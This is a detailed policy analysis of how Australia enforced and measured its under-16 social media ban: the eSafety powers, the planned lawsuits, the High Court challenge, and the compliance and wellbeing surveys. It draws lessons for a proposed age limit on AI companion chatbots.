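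Parliament took longer this time. The Senate sent the bill to an eight-week inquiry in early July (Maguire, 2026, *Australian bill strengthening under-16 social media ban delayed for inquiry*), and the committee backed it in late August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). The government returned the bill to the Senate in September, and by 20 October both the powers and the higher fine were in place.

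In *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, objects that the new powers require a third party to hand over documents whenever the commissioner believes on "reasonable grounds" that they are relevant to compliance. It calls the likely result "regulatory fishing expeditions". The objection is fairly weak for social media, because eSafety mostly needs contracts, settings and test results from vendors. It is stronger for companion chatbots, because the company that hosts an app or supplies its model may hold users' conversations, some of which will be more private than a medical record.

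A chatbot law should therefore let the regulator demand system documents on reasonable grounds, but require a judge's approval before it can obtain identifiable conversations. In most cases the regulator won't need those conversations, because it can ask the operator how many users have mentioned being in Year 8, how the software responded and how many of those users still have access. It can also open test accounts and keep its own transcripts.

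### Investigations and the planned lawsuit

Inman Grant began by sending compulsory notices to the ten platforms on eSafety's list. By March 2026 she had opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected all five to face legal action in the Federal Court. Wells told Bloomberg that the commissioner was using her new powers to prepare the case, which had not yet been filed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*). The government was still preparing it on 4 November, so no court had decided what "reasonable steps" means in the law's first eleven months.

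Meta also faces a class action in Australia over alleged harm to children, as de Guzman reported in *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (2026). That suit is separate from eSafety's planned case.

eSafety will have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard in civil cases, although Australian judges expect stronger evidence for a more serious allegation. It must show that each service meets the Act's definition of an age-restricted social media platform, that the company it sues provides the service, and that the company failed to take reasonable steps during a stated period. The last point will probably take up most of the trial. Evidence that thousands of 14-year-olds have accounts will help, but the court will also want to know what else the company could have done, what it knew at the time and why it did not act.

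In the High Court on 4 November, the government's lawyer, Stephen Lloyd, said it was unclear whether children were still on the platforms because age-check technology was weak or because the platforms had failed to implement it. To win, eSafety needs to show that much of the problem came from the company's own choices, such as letting users retry a face scan until they passed.

Meta has already set out part of a defence. In August it said it had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that it uses AI to search posts and profiles for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. It complained that platforms were taking inconsistent approaches, and argued that operating systems or app stores should supply one reliable age signal. eSafety can reply that a company must take the steps available now, even if a better system would help later.

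A platform that obeyed the privacy rules in section 63F has destroyed the selfies it collected for age checks, so eSafety cannot go back and see whether a particular 13-year-old looked 16. eSafety will have to rely on settings, statistics, staff evidence and its own test accounts. An operator of a companion app should expect to be judged on the same kinds of evidence, and should keep dated records of its pass marks, retry limits and test results.

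A chatbot regulator could act sooner if the law let it issue formal warnings. It would name the inadequate practice and give the operator perhaps 30 days to fix it, and ignoring the warning would itself be a breach. If the operator appealed, the regulator would still have to defend the warning, but it would have to justify it for only that practice, not the operator's whole system.

### The High Court challenges

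Two challengers have asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, to strike down the minimum-age law. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney-based rights group, filed its case in November 2025, and Reddit followed on 12 December, two days after the duty began. All seven judges heard the cases on 3 and 4 November 2026. As of 3 December, the court's case page, *The Digital Freedom Project Incorporated & Ors v The Commonwealth of Australia*, listed no judgment.

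Australia's High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the Constitution, which contains no general right to free speech. The Court reasoned that people can't choose their representatives properly unless they can discuss politics. The freedom limits Parliament's power but doesn't give individuals a right they can use against a company. A law may restrict political communication if it has a legitimate purpose and the restriction is proportionate. To decide whether it is proportionate, judges ask whether the law can serve its purpose, whether an obvious and equally practical alternative would restrict less, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

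The government accepts that the minimum-age law burdens political communication but argues that the law is proportionate (Sinha, 2026, *Reddit's court challenge sees Australian government defend teen social media ban*). Lloyd told the judges that the burden was "indirect and modest in extent", because children can still see some content without an account and the law doesn't favour any political view. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" and a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Reddit says in its filing that under-16s will soon be voters and that their views already influence those of parents and teachers, according to Capital Brief.

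Reddit also wants the court to declare that, even if the law is valid, Reddit falls outside the definition of an age-restricted platform because its users do not interact "in a social manner", AAP reports. A ruling for Reddit on that point alone would leave the duty in force for other platforms. The Digital Freedom Project has to show that it is entitled to sue. Its two 15-year-old co-plaintiffs withdrew over concerns that they might have to pay legal costs if the case failed, so it now relies on its own aims and on having members under 16.

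An Australian age limit for companion chatbots would probably burden political communication less than the social media age limit does. A 14-year-old who loses access to a romantic character loses very little political debate and can still argue about an election with other people. But if the limit covered general-purpose chatbots, it would cut her off from a tool that many people use to find out what a policy means. That is another reason to define companion services narrowly.

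A bigger problem for a chatbot age limit could be that an alternative exists. By late 2027, Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act should require providers to stop chatbots from simulating intimacy in ways that lead children to depend on them. Someone challenging the age limit could argue that this duty already protects children with less restriction. The government would need evidence that changing the chatbot was not enough, and that evidence ought to come from how the duty has worked in practice. The government could also point out that a provider can control who uses a chatbot more reliably than it can control thousands of conversations.

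The court might rule against the government because of details that a chatbot law could avoid, such as the choice of platforms. If it ruled instead that a general bar on accounts went too far for any purpose, Australia would have to rely on design duties. Neither ruling would bind New Zealand, whose courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

### Free speech and age checks in the United States

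American free-speech law restricts age limits more than Australian law does, because the First Amendment protects speech of all kinds, including much of what minors say and read. A legal dispute over companion chatbots would likely center on two Supreme Court decisions.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires certain pornographic websites to verify that their users are adults. Minors have no constitutional right to such material, so the majority treated the check as an incidental burden on adults and applied a moderately demanding test. The reasoning supports age checks for sexual role-play with a chatbot.

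In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had to show that the ban was necessary to serve a compelling interest, but the Court found that its studies showed correlation rather than cause. Most research on AI companions has the same weakness, and a companion that offers only friendship is closer to a video game than to a pornographic website. If courts treat conversations with companions as speech, a state would need much better evidence than exists today to bar minors from the friendly ones.

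A chatbot's words may not be protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Megan Garcia's case. But the user's own words are protected, and an adult who wants to talk anonymously about her illness can object to showing a passport first. The GUARD Act as introduced would make every chatbot user verify their age, so it is more exposed to this objection than a law covering only companion chatbots. Using an age signal from the phone, with a document as a last resort, would also reduce the burden on adults.

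Lower courts have ruled inconsistently on age rules for social media. In the spring of 2025, federal judges struck down such laws in Arkansas and Ohio in cases brought by NetChoice, a technology trade group. That August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while the litigation continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A state that adopts both an account rule and a design duty for chatbots should write each to stand alone, so that an order blocking one before its start date doesn't suspend the other.

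### Small and offshore companion apps

Fines are reasonably easy to collect from large developers, which have offices, staff and bank accounts in many countries. A companion app may be run by five people on a rented server in a country whose government is unwilling to help. An Australian court can order them to pay, but courts in other countries often refuse to enforce a foreign government's fines. The United States has also warned that Australia's duty of care law will lead to censorship of lawful speech, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, so the US government is unlikely to be eager to help enforce such rules against American companies.

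A regulator can instead act through companies that have local operations. Under the September draft of the Digital Duty of Care bill, published by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, eSafety could give an app store or a search engine a removal notice. The recipient would have to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it within 24 hours, unless eSafety allowed longer. The penalty for not complying would be 6,000 penalty units, or about A$2.2 million, and the usual multiplier for corporations would raise it to A$10.9 million. The company would have to comply only as far as it can.

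The 24-hour deadline suits the draft's target, apps that make fake nude images, but not a companion app with adult customers. Removal could ruin a small business whose main fault was a badly chosen pass mark. The operator should first get a warning, time to respond and access to a quick independent review. The regulator could keep the short deadline for operators that do not reply.

Removing an app from app stores and search results makes it hard to find, but people who already installed it can usually keep using it, and anyone who knows the web address can go there directly. Internet providers could block the address, and New Zealand's bill would let a court order them to, but a child can often get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country. Payment companies might be more effective against apps that rely on subscriptions if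 they refused to process the payments, because an operator that cannot charge Australian cards has little reason to serve Australians. A free app that makes money from data or advertising would be unaffected.

Some operators will leave Australia voluntarily. A hypothetical app with 60,000 users worldwide might have 1,000 in Australia, 50 of whom pay A$15 a month. It would earn A$9,000 a year there, which might not cover a single vendor contract, let alone legal advice. Blocking Australian users would be the rational choice, and a lawful one if the block worked. Simple guidance for very small services would make staying cheaper, and so would a low price that the regulator negotiated with several age-check vendors.

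When an operator withdraws its app from a country, children there are protected from it, but adults lose it too, and some of them may have talked to the same character for years. Some will look for a replacement, and the easiest apps to join may be the ones that ignore the law. A law could require a departing operator to give 30 days' notice, let adults download their conversations, tell users where to find support and delete the data it collected for age checks. An operator with no local presence might ignore these conditions too, but app stores could include them in their contracts with developers, so that a developer who broke them would risk losing its listings in every country.

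## Measuring whether the duty works

Section 63D sets no limit on how many underage accounts a platform may miss, so a regulator has to judge whether each company did enough. Legislators also want to know whether children are better off. Most of the Australian evidence comes from the law's first five months, and it covers what companies did in much more detail than how children were affected.

### The count of closed accounts

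In June 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted more than 5 million accounts. They had already reached 4.7 million by mid-December 2025, probably because many account holders had given their real age.

The total number of closed accounts seems too high for the number of children. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 10 to 17, so roughly 1.9 million are aged 10 to 15. In eSafety's survey of that younger group, about half had an account they had used in the month before the law began, and a third of those children said a platform had since closed one. That comes to around 340,000 children, which would mean nearly 15 closed accounts each. Most of the closed accounts were probably dormant, duplicates or not held by children in that age group.

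The count shows that platforms could act quickly on information they already had, but it doesn't measure how many children they missed, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

### What the surveys found

eSafety is following more than 4,000 children for two years with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The first results, in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), cover 803 children who answered just before the law began and again three months later. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents over much the same period for the medical journal BMJ.

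Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues questioned teenagers only after the law had begun for *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a working paper by economists and psychologists at Chicago and elsewhere. Two larger surveys also questioned them only after that date. One was by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity (ProPakistani, *Over 60% Australian Teens Are Still Using Social Media Despite The Ban*, 2026), and the other was a YouGov poll for the television programme 7NEWS Spotlight (Greenhalgh, *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*). eSafety had also surveyed parents for its March compliance report.

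| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, children | 803 aged 10–15, November–December 2025 and March–April 2026 | Own account on a restricted platform, used in the past four weeks | 52.4%, then 42.1% |
| Same survey | Same children | Any use of a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9%, then 81.5% |
| eSafety, parents | Parents, January–February 2026 | Child who had an account still has it | About 7 in 10 |
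| Barnes and colleagues | 408 aged 12–16, before the law and three months after | Under-16s who used a restricted platform in the past week | More than 85% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 507 aged 14–18, March–April 2026 | 14- and 15-year-olds who used a restricted platform in the past week | 63.8% |
| Molly Rose Foundation | 1,050 aged 12–15, March 2026 | Those with earlier access who still have an active account | 61% |
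| YouGov for 7NEWS | 1,500 aged 13–15, about five months after the start | Daily use of social media | 85% |

### Why the figures differ

In one survey, 42% of children had social media accounts and 81.5% used social media, which the law does not forbid. The difference is clearest for YouTube, where the share of children with their own account fell from 33% to 23%, but the share who watched it fell only from 78% to 74%, a change small enough to be chance. The drop in accounts is a considerable success on the law's own terms, but a parent who wanted less YouTube at home would hardly have noticed a change.

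Other figures differ because they are percentages of different groups. The parents' figure of seven in ten covers only children who already had accounts, a detail that news reports often omit. The news site GMX, for example, reported that seven in ten parents said their underage child still had an account. In the children's survey, 37% of all children had an account both before and after. That is about 71% of those who started with one, which agrees with the parents' figure.

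The Chicago paper found that 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the past week. It is often quoted as showing that about 73% ignore the ban, but that figure is the 63.8% divided by the 87.1% of 16- to 18-year-olds who had used one. Bursztyn and colleagues used the older teenagers to estimate what the younger ones would have done without the law, which puts compliance at 27%. The estimate depends on the comparison group. Compliance was about 21% if 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have behaved like Australian 16-year-olds, 81% of whom used the platforms, and 35% if they would have behaved like Americans their own age. "Compliance" is also a loose term here, because the 63.8% includes any teenagers who only watched without logging in, which the law allows.

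The hardest difference to explain is between the Chicago and BMJ results for 14- and 15-year-olds. Both surveys covered the past week and were run in the same months, yet one found 64% using restricted platforms and the other 89%. Embarrassment is unlikely to be the cause, because Bursztyn and colleagues also used a technique that lets respondents answer without revealing their own behaviour, and got almost the same figure. The cause is probably a difference in samples. The BMJ team recruited partly through social media advertisements, and two-thirds of its participants lived in New South Wales. The Chicago team used a panel company, Youth Insight, which also worked on the Molly Rose Foundation's survey, so the similarity between those two results is weaker confirmation than it appears.

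The BMJ figure may be too low. The published percentages appear to be shares of everyone recruited, including 26 under-16s who did not answer the second survey. Excluding them would raise the figure to about 95% and remove most of the small fall in access since the first survey.

### What the BMJ study could detect

In the most ambitious attempt to isolate the law's effect, Barnes and colleagues compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, reasoning that the two groups should be alike except that the law covers only the younger one. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points one way to 83 the other, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction or none. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included, and narrowing the interval to ten points either way would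 have taken roughly 75 times as many.

The team had planned a sample that could detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, a larger drop than most people would now expect. It also found that neighbourhood wealth differed between participants on either side of the age line, so the two groups were not quite alike to begin with.

The simpler before-and-after figures are more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. The groups are small and some of the gap may be chance, but a modest effect on older children fits these numbers better than no effect. Press reports that the study showed the ban had failed go further than the data.

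### What the figures show about "reasonable steps"

The best evidence about the companies' conduct comes from children who kept their accounts. eSafety asked 357 of them why and let them give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got it wrong | 18.2% |
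| Got round the check another way, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| Opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account and the platform left it open | 4.1% |

The reasons near the top are mostly within a company's control. Even a careful company's face scans will misjudge some 15-year-olds, given the limited accuracy of these checks near the age limit, but a company has little excuse for failing to question a child at all. A regulator should still be careful with the 50.2%, because a child cannot tell whether a platform never checked or silently examined the account and wrongly concluded that its holder was an adult. The difference would matter in court, and only the company's records can show which happened.

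The Chicago survey found much more evasion. Among teenagers affected by the restrictions, 57% had lied when a platform asked their age, 42% had used a parent's or older sibling's account and 30% had used a VPN. Those figures and eSafety's can both be right, because children who haven't been challenged don't need a VPN, and 64% of the 14- and 15-year-olds in the Chicago survey had not lost an account. If platforms start checking properly, evasion should rise, and a regulator shouldn't take that as a sign that the checks have failed.

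The age checks that children did encounter were often weak. Barnes and colleagues found that, among 14- and 15-year-olds who still used the platforms, 39% remembered a platform asking how old they were and 27% remembered one asking for a selfie. eSafety does not accept asking for a user's age as enough on its own.

iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the law in July by comparing it with minimum drinking ages. The comparison is fair, since some 16-year-olds get served alcohol and few people want to abolish the drinking age. But a pub that had never asked half its regular underage customers for ID would be in trouble with the licensing authority.

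### Whether the early fall will last

Bursztyn and colleagues expect compliance to fall. In a second survey of 328 teenagers, the 14- and 15-year-olds wanted 68% of their peers off the platforms before they would leave themselves, and believed that about 30% had left. Teenagers also saw those who obeyed the ban as less popular. What people say they would do doesn't reliably predict what they will do, and two of the researchers have a financial interest in a company that makes digital wellness tools. But friends did seem to matter. Among 14- and 15-year-olds who thought most of their close friends were still on the platforms, 81% were on them too, compared with 37% of the rest.

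In eSafety's survey, perceptions had moved a little the other way. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. Parents were no less worried about their child being left out.

By late August, use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat was rising among children aged 10 to 15, according to data from the parental-control app Qustodio reported in CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026). The app records what children do instead of relying on their memory, but families who install it are hardly typical. eSafety scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026 and its twelve-month survey for November and December, which should show whether Qustodio's families are unusual.

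### Wellbeing

eSafety found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing after three months. Nearly two-thirds of children said the law had not affected them. About 20% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one, both far below what the children had predicted beforehand.

We cannot tell from these results whether losing an account helps a child, because so few children lost one. Only 13% went from having an account to having none, and most of those kept using the platforms logged out. If only that 13% benefited, the survey average would move by about an eighth of their benefit. The smallest change eSafety's survey detected was 0.09 standard deviations, so those children would have had to improve by around 0.7 standard deviations for the average to show it. Very few policies of any kind improve mental health that much. eSafety plans to compare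 children who kept accounts with those who lost them once it has larger samples.

Teenagers who had stopped using the platforms told the Chicago researchers that they felt less pressure to check their phones and spent more quality time with family and friends. They also said they were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. Since they had chosen to stop, their experience may not match that of a child whose account was removed.

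One unwelcome effect was that, among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23% to 33%. Among those aged 10 to 12, it reached 49%. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume the law has dealt with it. Either way, parents' reports become less reliable just as a regulator starts relying on them. The concern is greater for AI companions, because many parents hadn't noticed their children using them even without a ban.

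### Where children went, including to chatbots

After the law began, the share of children who messaged daily rose from 41% to 52%, mainly among girls, and the share who gamed online daily rose from 26% to 29%. More children also used Pinterest and BeReal, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, and Reddit and Kick, which it had. Some of these changes may be seasonal, because the first survey took place at the end of the school year and the second during term, and there was no comparison group.

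Neither of the two studies that covered AI use found children moving to it. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants and companions. Barnes and colleagues asked only about companions. Depending on age group, 23% to 40% of children said they were spending less time with them, and 8% to 12% said they were spending more.

That second result is doubtful, because only 8% of children in a separate eSafety survey from about the same time had ever used a companion, so a quarter or more could not have cut back. Some respondents probably had ChatGPT in mind, and others may have ticked "less" when they meant "hardly ever". eSafety's question could hide an increase, because it grouped companions with assistants that children use for homework, and companion use could double without noticeably changing the total. Most children were also still on social media,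 so they had little reason to look for a substitute. The surveys do not appear to show a move to companions so far, but they would probably have missed a small one.

### How chatbot providers responded to the Codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes began applying to chatbots on 9 March 2026. A week earlier, Reuters examined the 50 most popular text-based AI products by asking each for restricted content, reading its published terms and contacting the company. It found that nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 filtered restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australians, and 30 had taken no visible steps (*Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*, 2026).

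Companion chatbots did worse than the average. Three-quarters had no working filter or age check and no plan for one, and one in six had no published email address for complaints, which the Codes also require. Most of the big assistants had begun to comply, though Grok had no age checks or text filters. Candy AI, Pi, Kindroid and Nomi said they would comply but didn't explain how, and HammerAI said it would at first block access from Australia.

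The review measured readiness with a week still to go, gave credit for promises, and could have missed work that a company kept private. A legislature planning an age limit should look mainly at the nine, because a content filter satisfies the Codes but would not keep any child off a companion chatbot.

eSafety's questions to four companion providers give a closer view, and three of the four changed their service in Australia in ways that affected who could chat. eSafety reports that Chub AI blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025, Chai stopped offering free chat there by 8 March, and Character.AI introduced age checks and ended open-ended chat for Australian under-18s in early 2026. Nomi also reported changes to its age checks. The Codes may not deserve all the credit, since eSafety had written to these companies months before and Character.AI was facing lawsuits in the United States.

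Some of these steps protect children less than they seem to. Chai's subscription deters a 12-year-old without a bank card, but payment doesn't prove age, since the card may be a parent's. Before Chub AI withdrew, it hid some companions from Australians behind a message advising them to use a VPN, which suggests that a company's own account of a block isn't reliable without outside testing.

UTS notes that the regulator is now monitoring whether companions meet the Codes. Repeating the Reuters exercise on the same 50 products would be an inexpensive way to publish the result, as long as it tested what each service did rather than relying on company announcements.

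### Why private conversations are harder to observe

A classmate, teacher or investigator may come across a 13-year-old's TikTok account, but only the company that runs a companion chatbot can see her conversations with it.

Researchers also struggle to find out what companion chatbots say to children. Barnes and colleagues checked some teenagers' answers against screenshots of their phones' usage records. The same method would show how long a child spent in a companion app, but not whether the character had asked her to keep a secret. Someone would have to read the conversation to learn that, and the children with the most to hide are unlikely to hand over their transcripts. Test accounts help, but they show what a chatbot says over a few hours to an adult pretending to be 14, and the worry is often about what it says to a real child after six months.

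The company could measure this itself, but the four providers had little data. Chub AI had no error rate for any of its monitoring tools. Nomi had once recorded error rates for some tools but had stopped. It had seven employees, none of whom worked only on safety. Chai described its error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI didn't report error rates, but it did test how common harmful material was and how much its classifiers caught. Those tests would be more useful if an outsider could check them.

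User reports are a poor replacement. Over three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, Chai 504 and Nomi none. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so no report about it could count as a breach. These counts make a service look safer if it has fewer rules and a smaller staff. They also miss children who like what the character is saying, because those children won't report it.

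A chatbot law could instead require the operator to run an agreed classifier on its own servers over a random sample of conversations. The operator would publish only totals, such as how often a character discouraged a user from leaving. An independent auditor would test the classifier on conversations written for that purpose. The results would be imperfect, but no investigator would have to read teenagers' messages.

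### How to judge a companion duty

Measurement has to start before the duty takes effect. eSafety's survey of 1,950 children in February and March 2026 provides a baseline for Australia, with 4% having used a companion in the past four weeks. Because so few children use companions, a fall in use would be hard to detect, a problem the social media surveys never had. The table gives the approximate number of children needed in each of two separate surveys for an 80% chance of detecting a fall at the standard 5% significance level.

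| Fall in past-month companion use | Children in each survey |
|---|---|
| 4% to 1% | 420 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% to 3.2% | 8,500 |

The last row shows a fall of one-fifth, about the same as the drop in social media accounts under the social media rule so far. A survey the size of eSafety's would reliably detect a law that halved companion use but would usually miss one that cut it by one-fifth. The government should pay for a larger sample or follow the same children over time, which would require fewer children. It should also survey 16- and 17-year-olds, whom an Australian-style limit would not cover, since a fall in both groups might only mean that companions had become less popular.

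Survey questions should name the apps and ask separately about accounts, use without an account, and confiding in a general-purpose assistant. If Character.AI loses 50,000 Australian children and ChatGPT gains 50,000 who talk to it about their loneliness, the duty has moved children to another service, perhaps a safer one. Phone-use records, which eSafety is already collecting alongside its surveys, would pick up small apps the survey didn't list and show whether blocked children turned to unfiltered services that ignore the law.

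Counting successful appeals can miss many of the adults an app wrongly blocks. Suppose an app refuses 20,000 people in a month, 1,000 appeal and 800 win. The operator could report that 4% of its refusals were mistakes. Suppose a regulator then offers 500 of the refused users, chosen at random, a quick, free check by a person, and 120 prove that they are adults. Probably at least 24% of the refusals, or about 4,800, were mistakes, and most of those people never appealed. Successful appeals can also overstate mistakes, because children win some of them. In eSafety's survey, 2.5% of the children who still had accounts had won an appeal.

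Dependence and distress need separate survey questions. eSafety's evaluation already asks whether children go without sleep or see less of friends and family because of being online, and how they feel when they can't get online. A companion survey could ask the same questions about a companion character, and whether the child would tell anyone if it upset them. eSafety is also linking its survey answers to school test results and to Medicare and prescription records, which is a good way to study social media but would work less well for companions. If 4% of children had recently used a companion, a sample of 4,121 would include about 165 users, too few to show a change in something as uncommon as a new prescription.

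The duty is most likely to distress children who lose a character they have talked to for months. Researchers should recruit them before the start date and question them a week, a month and six months after access ends. If the law allows a phase-out, operators could decide by lottery which accounts close in the first month and which in the second. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of losing the character more reliably than any study of the social media ban has, and no child would keep access more than a few weeks longer than another. Operators should exclude from the lottery any children whose messages suggest they are in crisis, and get them help from a person.

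None of these outcomes alone should decide whether an operator has broken the law. To bring a case against a company, the regulator needs evidence about that company's systems, such as how many test accounts got in, how many tries they needed and what happened after someone reported a child. The regulator's own performance deserves the same scrutiny. eSafety published its survey instruments and had outside academics review its first report, but it is still evaluating a law that it enforces. A duty for companion chatbots would do better with an evaluator who has no stake in the result and can publish it without the regulator's approval.
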